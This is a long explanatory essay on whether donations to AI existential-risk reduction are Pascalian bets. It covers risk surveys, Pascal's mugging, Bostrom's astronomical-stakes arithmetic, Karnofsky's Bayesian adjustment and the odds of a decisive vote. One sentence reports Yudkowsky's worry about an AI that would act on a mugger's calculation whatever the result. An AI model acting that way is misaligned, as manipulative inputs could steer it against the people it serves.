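# Whether marginal donations to AI risk reduction are Pascalian bets

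## What makes a bet Pascalian and which probability matters

Some people donate money to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their donations fund work such as technical research on AI safety and policy work. Some critics call this giving Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that a person unsure about God should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. These critics argue that a single donation has almost no chance of changing what happens, and that it looks worthwhile only because the donor multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous payoff.

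Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give and thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. That chance is not remote, but her gift could still be a Pascalian bet, because governments, AI companies and thousands of other donors will largely determine the outcome whether she gives or not. She needs to know how much her gift reduces the chance of catastrophe if everyone else's giving stays the same. Judging a gift this way means treating it as a marginal donation.

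### Expected value and the two probabilities

The standard way to weigh a decision like hers is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and A has an expected value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would work better.

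Two different probabilities enter the donor's version of this sum. Her 20% is the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if she does nothing (in the case of AI, people often call it "p(doom)"). The difference-making probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens without her gift but not with it. Her gift's expected value depends on the change in risk:

$$\text{risk reduction} = P(\text{catastrophe without the gift}) - P(\text{catastrophe with the gift})$$

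$$\text{expected value} = \text{risk reduction} \times \text{value at stake}$$

The probability of a catastrophe can be high even when the probability that a gift prevents it is tiny. Suppose the risk is 0.200000000 without the gift and 0.199999999 with it. The baseline risk is 20%, but the reduction is one in a billion, and it could be a thousand times smaller with the same baseline. The baseline only limits how large the reduction can be, since a gift cannot prevent a catastrophe that was not going to happen.

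The risk reduction equals the difference-making probability only if the gift cannot do harm. But a gift might speed up dangerous research or provoke a political backlash, and so cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The formula subtracts the probability of that outcome, so the risk reduction can be negative.

The reduction in risk is the baseline risk times the fraction of that risk which the gift removes. In the invented case, the gift removes one part in 200 million of a 20% risk. The baseline affects the donor's chance of making a difference only as a multiplier. If she decided that the baseline was really 2%, and kept the fraction fixed, her chance would fall tenfold, to one in ten billion.

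If we count only the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, reducing its probability by one in a billion saves about eight lives in expectation. That would be a very good return on a $1,000 donation, even though the donation would almost certainly change nothing.

### Three meanings of "Pascalian"

People who call such a gift Pascalian may have any of three complaints in mind.

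In the plainest sense, a bet is Pascalian if its probability of making a difference is tiny, regardless of anything else about it. The donor's one-in-a-billion chance surely qualifies, but people who use the word "tiny" rarely give a numerical cutoff.

Another objection is that the probability, whatever its size, is a guess without evidence behind it. Nobody can rerun the century with and without her $1,000 to compare how often catastrophe occurs. If she chose one in a billion because it sounded modest, she could as easily have chosen one in a million or one in a trillion, which would have multiplied or divided her expected value by a thousand.

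Another complaint is that only an enormous payoff makes the bet look good. Every bet improves as the payoff grows, so it is more useful to ask how large the stake must be for the gift to be worth making. By the formula, the smallest such stake is the good the money would do elsewhere divided by the risk reduction. If the donor's $1,000 would save a fifth of a life on average at a health charity (another invented figure), a risk reduction of one in a billion requires a stake of at least 200 million lives, which is huge but still a small part of the present population. A reduction of one in a quadrillion requires 200 trillion lives, about 24,000 times the number of people alive. The gift then makes sense only for someone who counts vast numbers of future people at close to full weight.

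A bet can meet one of these tests and fail another. A $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-300-million chance at a billion-dollar jackpot is very unlikely to win, and only the jackpot makes it look good (it is worth about $3.30 on average, before tax and the risk of having to share), but the rules of the draw fix the odds. Someone who lends money to a cousin opening a restaurant has to guess the chance of success, but that chance is respectable and the return is ordinary. In the thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises astronomical benefits in exchange for a wallet, and this bet meets all three tests. A $10,000 donation, a safety researcher's career and a billion-dollar programme each have to be checked against every test separately, because an answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

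### Fanaticism and probability discounting

Whether it is a mistake to take a Pascalian bet depends partly on how a person thinks very small probabilities should count. Two technical terms name the main positions.

In decision theory, "fanaticism" is a neutral term for the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a certain good if the uncertain outcome is sufficiently greater. For example, a fanatic accepts that a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving some finite number of lives is better than saving one life for sure. The full definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers bad outcomes, so that a certain loss, however heavy, is preferable to a tiny risk of something sufficiently worse. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be is a fanatic, because a chance *p* of saving *N* lives has an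 expected value of *p* × *N* lives, which exceeds one whenever *N* is larger than 1/*p*. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to give up on expected value or simply a surprising truth.

Probability discounting is the policy of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. The philosophers Nicholas J. J. Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived this old idea. If the threshold is one in a million, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving *N* lives counts for nothing, however large *N* is. A discounter has to choose both a threshold and the probability it applies to. The second choice determines whether the donor's bet is discounted, because her 20% chance of catastrophe is well above a one-in-a-million threshold, but her one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it is below.

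### Current estimates of the baseline risk

The donor's 20% was made up, but it falls within the range that people who work on AI give. How far we can rely on the published numbers depends on what question people were answering when they gave them.

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its main question on extinction, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is how likely AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. Across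 three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Public accounts of the 10% figure often leave out the question's wording. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with current methods, described the median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

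The sample may also represent the field poorly. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Staff at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the narrower worry that respondents dropped out partway and skewed the answers. In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. That is reassuring about dropouts, but it doesn't show how the nine in ten who never replied to the later survey would have answered.

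AI Impacts adds that four variants of the extinction question drew similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. This is a weaker answer to the objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that framing questions around extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat, because all four variants share that framing.

A forecast tied to a death toll is easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel of AI experts polled between 19 May and 10 June 2026 on whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and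 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

These forecasts are conditional on the pace of progress, so combining them into a single number requires estimating how likely each pace is. They also aren't directly comparable to the AI Impacts median, even where both are 10%. The panel's question is broader than extinction, since most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would not end the species, but it would not count a permanent loss of control that killed no one.

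Other surveys use an even lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A donor who multiplied those percentages by the value of humanity's whole future would be making a serious error.

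Even when people share a definition, their estimates differ widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong track records. The worried group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. More recent polls show no sign of convergence. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a further group declined to give a figure because too little is known. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers,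 in which just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

The baseline risk is not tiny on most of these estimates, but it is largely a guess. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to disproof and otherwise resemble religious arguments. Her objection has some force against a bare percentage, but the lack of a good estimate is no reason to put the risk at zero.

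This disagreement matters less for the donor, though. Suppose her gift removes one part in 200 million of whatever risk there is. Her chance of making the difference is then about six in a trillion on the sceptics' 0.12% and four in a billion on the most pessimistic professor's 80%. These chances differ by a factor of nearly 700, entirely because the baselines differ. But the one part in 200 million is an invented figure, and forecasts of catastrophe provide no evidence about it. To estimate that fraction, she would have to look at what her money pays for.

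## The stranger's offer and the argument from astronomical stakes

A donor who can't estimate how much her gift reduces the risk might decide that she doesn't need to, because any chance of preventing a bad enough existential catastrophe could seem worth $1,000. As Pascal's mugging illustrates, the same reasoning favours handing money to a stranger who is almost certainly lying.

### The mugging

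Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which one arrow is an ordinary power, so $3\uparrow 3 = 3^3 = 27$. Two arrows stack the powers, so $3\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

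The mugger's threat involves a huge but finite number, whereas Pascal's wager offered an infinite reward. A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Their infinite rewards are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel out. That argument is harder to make about the mugger, because the good and bad effects of paying him would cancel only if their probabilities matched exactly. Any mismatch, multiplied by a number that large, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

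The philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back 100 livres the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, but Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

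So the mugger stops offering money. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite number of extra happy days of life. Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. He also agrees that 10 livres are worth about one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and the expected value is

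$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100 \text{ happy days}$$

at a cost of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

### Why doubting the stranger does not settle it

Pascal already thinks the mugger is lying, which is the obvious response, and he has estimated how likely that is. If he made a mistake, it may have been giving every possible promise the same probability before hearing how large the promise was. He was more careful when the mugger offered money, and doubted him more as the offer grew. If the chance that the mugger delivers *N* happy days falls at least as fast as 1/*N*, raising *N* never makes the offer more attractive.

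Yudkowsky worried that a respectable way of assigning probabilities doesn't behave like this. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. Magic powers from outside the universe take a long program to describe, so their probability is minute. But raising the number of victims adds very little to the program, because a few symbols can express $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. The number of victims can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky asks the reader to picture a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying the mugger's number by that fraction leaves it practically unchanged.

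He did not conclude that anyone should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than give up the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution. His concern was an AI that would act on the calculation whatever the result.

Someone could still insist that the probability she assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who trained in philosophy, answers with an argument he adapted from Yudkowsky. In his example, a mugger asks for $5 to save $10^{10^{10^{10}}}$ lives in another dimension. Suppose that, right after the mugger asks, a hole opens in the sky, an alien climbs out shouting threats, and the mugger pulls you through a portal. Over the next few days, everything you see fits his story. If you would eventually believe him, Kokotajlo argues, then you can't have started with a probability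 as low as one in $10^{10^{10^{10}}}$.

The reason lies in how evidence changes odds. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if he is honest})}{P(\text{evidence if he is lying})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that someone who met an ordinary liar would have a one in $10^{30}$ chance of hallucinating an adventure like that. Then the adventure can multiply the odds that he is telling the truth by at most $10^{30}$. A person who started at one in $10^{100}$ would still think afterwards that she had almost certainly imagined everything. To end up at even odds, she must have started at one in $10^{30}$ or better, which is far too high to offset the lives he promises.

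The argument is good against anyone who claims to be practically certain that the mugger has no powers. It is weaker against doubts about the number of lives at stake. A week of seeing portals and aliens might convince you that the man can travel between dimensions, but nobody could count the lives, so you could still suspect that he exaggerated the total. You might also accept that astronomical payoffs are possible but doubt that paying this man is the best way to get one, since you could keep the five dollars for somebody who demonstrates such powers first.

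So someone who maximises expected value without limit can't justify refusing the stranger only on the grounds that he is probably lying. She also needs a reason to think that the probability falls steeply enough as the promise grows, or that paying is no more likely than refusing to bring about what he promises.

### God's coin

In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley adapted the mugging to test a common defence of AI safety work. When critics call the work a Pascal's mugging, defenders often reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. In Thornley's story, God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he is telling the truth, but he reminds you that the coin will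 decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%.

The reply is no reason to hand over the wallet. Your payment makes a difference only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, and the chance of that is one in two bajillion. Even if you were certain to go to hell without his help, that chance would only double. So a bet with a minute chance of making a difference is still Pascalian, however high the baseline risk is.

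The stranger's offer doesn't prove that the odds in AI safety work are as low as those in Pascal's mugging, because Thornley stipulated the stranger's odds. He thinks the real ones are much better because the outcome is still unsettled and his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak support, since the same four introductions separate people from countless decisions they have never influenced, and he offers no estimate. He also accepts that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of averting one. A better reason to distinguish the two cases is that researchers can test a safety technique on existing AI models and legislators can pass laws on AI, while nothing connects the stranger to the coin.

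Some of Thornley's readers defended the phrase he was attacking. In their experience, people usually say "p(doom) is high" in arguments about what a government or a whole society should do. The sceptic in those arguments tends to grant that strong collective action would reduce the risk, and doubts only that there is much risk to reduce. A high p(doom) answers that doubt directly. Thornley agreed. He thought it safe to assume that if the risk is high, the world or the US government has a good chance of averting it, but far too doubtful to assume the same of an individual. (Another reader argued that many small efforts can add up to a large reduction, a point that matters most for a billion-dollar programme.)

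Some people also make the reverse mistake of calling anything with high stakes a Pascal's mugging. The online reference entry *Pascal's mugging* warns against this, since the label requires both very high stakes and a very small probability.

### Bostrom's calculation

One well-known argument for reducing existential risk resembles the stranger's, because both depend on huge stakes to make up for a minute chance of success. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists. He then estimates how many lives an existential catastrophe would prevent.

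His most conservative estimate leaves out space travel and digital minds. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, and each lives for about a century, there could be $10^{16}$ future lives. One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-8}$, so a reduction in risk of that size is worth

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8} \text{ lives}$$

or a hundred million lives in expectation.

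His larger estimate supposes that people colonise space and that most future minds run on computers, which could allow $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves $10^{50}$ expected lives. He then concludes that reducing the risk by even a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-20}$, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or $10^{20}$ lives. But his inputs give $10^{-20} \times 10^{50} = 10^{30}$ lives, so he understates his own result by a factor of ten billion.

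The two estimates lead to different conclusions about where the donor should give. On the conservative one, a risk reduction of $10^{-20}$ would save a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation. If her $1,000 could save a fifth of a life at a health charity, she should give it there instead. Reductions this small look worthwhile only if she allows some chance that the digital minds, or something similar, will exist. But with $10^{52}$ lives at stake, even a minute chance would be enough, even if she counted each of those lives for far less than a present one.

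Even the conservative estimate assumes that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will survive for the whole billion years. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, treats it as an error to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, for ever. After surviving this century it can expect only about four more, and at a billion lives per century that makes 4 billion future lives instead of $10^{16}$. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 40 future lives, which is still a lot for one gift to achieve but would be a poor return on a large programme. People who defend his figure have to argue that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity gets through the present danger.

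Bostrom states the argument more cautiously than some people who quote him. He writes that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. He also describes his advice to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb at best.

### The dispute of 2015

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, brought the calculation to a wider public. In the summer of 2015 he attended a conference at Google's California campus on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He described it in an article that NextBillion excerpted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) quotes a common response he heard when he questioned the attention given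 to AI: even a very small likelihood of reducing AI risk "still trumps global poverty", because $10^{52}$ future people are at stake. Matthews objected that this logic could defend almost anything, and compared it to paying a wizard.

Matthews also objected that the probabilities in these arguments "are literally just made up". A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might cut the chance that AI kills everyone by $10^{-17}$, which would save $10^{35}$ lives in expectation. Or the reduction might have about 65 zeros after the decimal point, in which case the donation would save a negligible fraction of one life. He doubted that anyone understands the risk well enough to tell which is right.

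The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He said that people working on AI risk generally agree that the argument is philosophically shaky, and that they neither depend on it nor use it often, but he defended it anyway. He counted Matthews's smaller number as $10^{-66}$ and claimed that nothing is ever that improbable. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, while a presidential election ends in an exact tie and he wins the lottery for the second week running. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gave Alexander $10^{-65}$. Anyone who accepts $10^{-66}$ therefore thinks this chain of events is ten times as likely to stop the AI as a $1,000 gift.

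Alexander's rule is false if taken literally. A shuffled pack of cards can fall in about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders, so whichever order comes up had a probability below $10^{-66}$. His point still holds for vague outcomes such as "the research helps", which can happen in many ways. He is also right that the exact probability hardly matters with $10^{50}$ expected lives at stake, since a risk reduction of either $10^{-17}$ or $10^{-40}$ would justify the gift.

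But Alexander's comparison leaves out the chance that a gift causes a catastrophe, which has to be subtracted from the chance that it prevents one. The good and bad effects of a grant might nearly cancel out without anything as unlikely as a tornado. His argument sets a plausible minimum for the chance that a gift prevents a catastrophe, but not for the difference between the two chances, which is what has to be multiplied by Bostrom's enormous stake.

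Nobody seems to have counted how many people relied on the argument. Matthews heard it repeatedly at one conference. Several years earlier, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, reported encountering numerous people who thought that charities working against extinction must be the best ones to support on "any imaginable probability of success". Yudkowsky, however, has said that he named the mugging to illustrate a fallacy, and that people worried about existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, agreed and offered a rough estimate of what a career in the field could achieve. The argument clearly had real supporters, but refuting it does not answer anyone who thinks that the odds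 are respectable.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Matthews complained that the numbers were invented, but he didn't say what a donor should do with an invented number. Karnofsky had already proposed an answer. He objects to taking a rough estimate at face value, even an unbiased one that is as likely to be too low as too high. He doesn't object to maximising expected value in principle.

Online reviews illustrate the idea. A new restaurant averages 5 stars from three reviews, and an older one averages 4.75 from 200. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, builds this judgement into its scores by adding 10 imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer. This pulls scores towards the average, most strongly for beers with few real reviews. With the same formula, the new restaurant would score about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

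Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. You begin with a prior, meaning your view before you see the estimate, based on how much good actions usually do. You then combine the two, giving each more weight the more precise it is (formally, each is weighted by the inverse of its variance). He applies this to the mugger as follows. Suppose your prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a certain action has a value of *X*, but the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice as much, so its error has a standard deviation of *X* too. The adjusted estimate is

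$$\frac{0 \times 1 + X \times \frac{1}{X^2}}{1 + \frac{1}{X^2}} = \frac{X}{X^2 + 1}$$

A claim of 1 gives 0.5, a claim of 10 gives about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 gives about 0.001. Above 1, larger promises from the mugger count for less. This fits the intuition that a stranger's threat to hurt one person deserves more attention than his threat to hurt a trillion.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If a claim of 10 had an error of 1, the adjusted value would be 5, and larger claims with the same error would have higher adjusted values. That seems right, since a well-supported claim should count.

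The adjustment is more vulnerable in its other assumption, the prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that his bell-shaped prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about $10^{22}$ times less likely than an average one. Someone who starts with this prior has more or less ruled out extraordinary results before looking at any evidence. Also, if the person who made the estimate already lowered it because it looked too good to be true, lowering it again mistakenly counts the same doubt twice.

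An example in the reply shows both why the adjustment works and how much it depends on the prior. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being useless, a 50% chance of being worth 1 unit, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. Their expected value is 0.51. An analyst who gets the right answer half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three at random, then reports that metawidgets are worth 100. He is four times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false, but it was so unlikely to begin with that the expected value rises only to about 0.54. If the initial chance of metawidgets being worth 100 had been 1%, with the difference taken from the chance that they are useless, the same report would have raised the expected value to about 4.4.

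Karnofsky answered that his prior concerned how good an action is relative to the alternatives, and that it didn't assign an extremely low probability to any particular event. Someone who compares a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving $10^{30}$ lives with an even chance of saving one may have overestimated the first, but may also have overlooked how helping one person affects others. He also agreed with the reply's title. He thought the adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and gives no strong reason to expect an impact, but not the case for one that shows it is likely to have an impact. Both sides therefore want a charity that works on AI to give evidence of its likely impact, but they differ over how much is enough.

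### When the evidence is too coarse

A donor who can't settle on a prior might conclude that her evidence doesn't support any particular tiny probability. Hayley Clatterbuck makes this case in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors. She first distinguishes two kinds of small probability. Anyone can calculate the minute chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row. But nobody has a model in which one mugger in a billion pays up, so putting the chance that a mugger is honest at one in a billion only expresses how unsure you are about what the world is like.

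Clatterbuck compares evidence to a measuring instrument. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, you can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence about the future also has limited resolution. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not an 11% chance from a 12% one. It is much harder to tell whether the chance that a stranger has a fortune to give away is one in a billion or one in 2 billion.

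In an example from Bradley Monton, a mugger promises you a billion dollars tomorrow for the single dollar in your wallet, and you think there's about a one in a billion chance that he's honest. But if you refuse, a second mugger might offer you 2 billion. In Clatterbuck's simplified version, you should keep your dollar if the chance of a second mugger is above one in 2 billion and pay if it is below. If your evidence is compatible with anything from zero to one in 900 million, the chance could be on either side of that threshold, and you can't calculate which choice is better. Clatterbuck argues that you may then treat such probabilities as zero and decide using the ones you can estimate.

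This gives probability discounting a better foundation than a cutoff chosen by feel. The threshold falls where the evidence can no longer distinguish one probability from another, so it can vary from case to case. Clatterbuck concedes that some arbitrariness remains, because a person still has to decide how unsure she must be before rounding. Her argument also doesn't support ignoring a small chance that is well understood, such as the odds printed on a lottery ticket.

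The hardest case for Clatterbuck's view involves an asteroid on course to destroy the Earth. You could pay for a missile whose chance of deflecting it is between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding that chance down to zero looks reckless, because wrongly doing nothing would be far worse than wasting the price of a missile. Her best answer is that coarse evidence permits rounding but doesn't require it. When all the remote possibilities favor the same action and one error would be so much worse than the other, a person has good practical reasons to act on a higher figure. Rounding is easier to defend when remote possibilities favor different actions, for instance if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards the Earth.

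A donation to AI safety could resemble either case. Clatterbuck advises caution when an action looks good because of extreme outcomes whose probability reflects ignorance more than evidence. She also warns against counting the chance that a new technology averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it backfires or brings the catastrophe sooner. A donor with some evidence that her donation is more likely to help than to harm is closer to the buyer of the missile, even if she can't say how much more likely. If she can't tell which is more likely, she doesn't know whether the donation's expected value is positive or negative, however large the stakes are.

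## Voting, airline safety and asteroid surveys: small chances people act on

Many people vote in national elections, and nearly all want airline pilots to practise for emergencies that hardly any pilot will face, though few would pay Pascal's mugger. A single vote or practice session, like paying the mugger, has only a tiny chance of making a difference. If voting and practising are sensible, a tiny chance of success isn't enough to make a bet a mistake, and a donor might hope that her gift to AI safety is more like a vote than like paying the mugger.

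### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Your vote decides a two-candidate election if the other voters split exactly evenly. Suppose there are 10 million other voters, and the forecasts tell you only that candidate A will get between 45% and 55% of their votes, with every total in that range equally likely. The range contains about a million possible totals and one of them is a tie, so your chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million. With 100 million voters and the same forecast, it is one in 10 million. In general,

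$$P(\text{decisive}) \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of other voters and *k* is the height of the forecast's probability density at a 50% share. Here *k* is 10, because the forecast squeezes all the probability into a tenth of the possible range. If every share from 0% to 100% were equally likely, *k* would be 1. It falls towards zero when a close result is very unlikely.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that the chance can't be much below 1/*n* unless one side is nearly certain to win. Ord assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The peak can't lie on both sides of 50%. On the side without it, no total is more likely than a tie, because probabilities only fall as you move away from the peak. That side contains *n*/2 totals, so the candidate who wins there has a chance of at most *n*/2 times the chance of a tie. Even if that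 candidate is the underdog, with a chance $p_u$ of winning, it follows that

$$P(\text{decisive}) \geq \frac{2p_u}{n}$$

In an election with 10 million voters where the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter has at least a one in 50 million chance of being decisive.

Some people put the chance of casting a decisive vote far lower. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discusses Ord's proof on his blog, mentions a "p = 10^-90 crowd" and partly blames innumeracy for their view (Gelman (2024), *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*). The chance of a tie does come out at about $10^{-90}$ if you treat a million voters as independent coin tosses, each with exactly a 51% chance of going to candidate A. But nobody knows before an election that this probability is exactly 51%. If it could easily be 50%, nearly all the chance of a tie comes from that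 possibility, which this model leaves out.

Ord's lower bound is very small in a one-sided contest. Gelman expected 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in the 2024 presidential election, and he put the chance of a tie there at far less than one in 20 million. One of his readers pointed out that the chance also depends on what the voter knows. An intelligence analyst who discovers the night before that a foreign government controls the voting machines should cut her estimate of the chance that her vote will be decisive to zero, regardless of the polls.

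A single vote can still affect who wins when a very close election goes to a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, the first count put Al Franken 215 votes behind, and he eventually won by 312 out of about 2.8 million. A recount mostly spreads a vote's influence over more possible results. An extra vote might improve a candidate's chances by one in a thousand at each of a thousand close results, which gives it about the same overall chance of changing the winner as if it decided the election at just one of them.

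Calculating the chance of deciding a US presidential election takes another step, because a tie in one state matters only if the winner needs that state's electoral votes. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. Using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election, they found that a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a one in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. The national average was one in 60 million. A forecaster who posts as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016 and found a chance of about one in 2 million in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and almost zero in Wyoming and Oklahoma.

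### What a vote is worth

In an exchange published as Salon's *Voting* (2008), Gelman agrees that voting for the sake of your own finances makes no sense. A one in 10 million chance of securing a $300 tax cut is worth three-thousandths of a cent. But a voter who cares about everyone else has to count the effect on the whole country. Suppose the better candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in total. An average vote in 2008 would then have been worth

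$$\frac{\$30\text{ billion}}{60\text{ million}} = \$500$$

and a vote in Colorado $3,000. A larger electorate doesn't make this kind of voting futile, because the number of people who benefit grows along with the number of voters.

Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, reduces the argument to two conditions. The better candidate must be worth at least twice as much to the average citizen as voting costs you, and your chance of being decisive must be at least one divided by the number of citizens. The average American voter of 2008 met the second condition about five times over. The factor of two makes sense if a coin toss would settle a tie, since the better candidate would win half of those tosses without you. (On that assumption, the dollar figures above should also be halved.)

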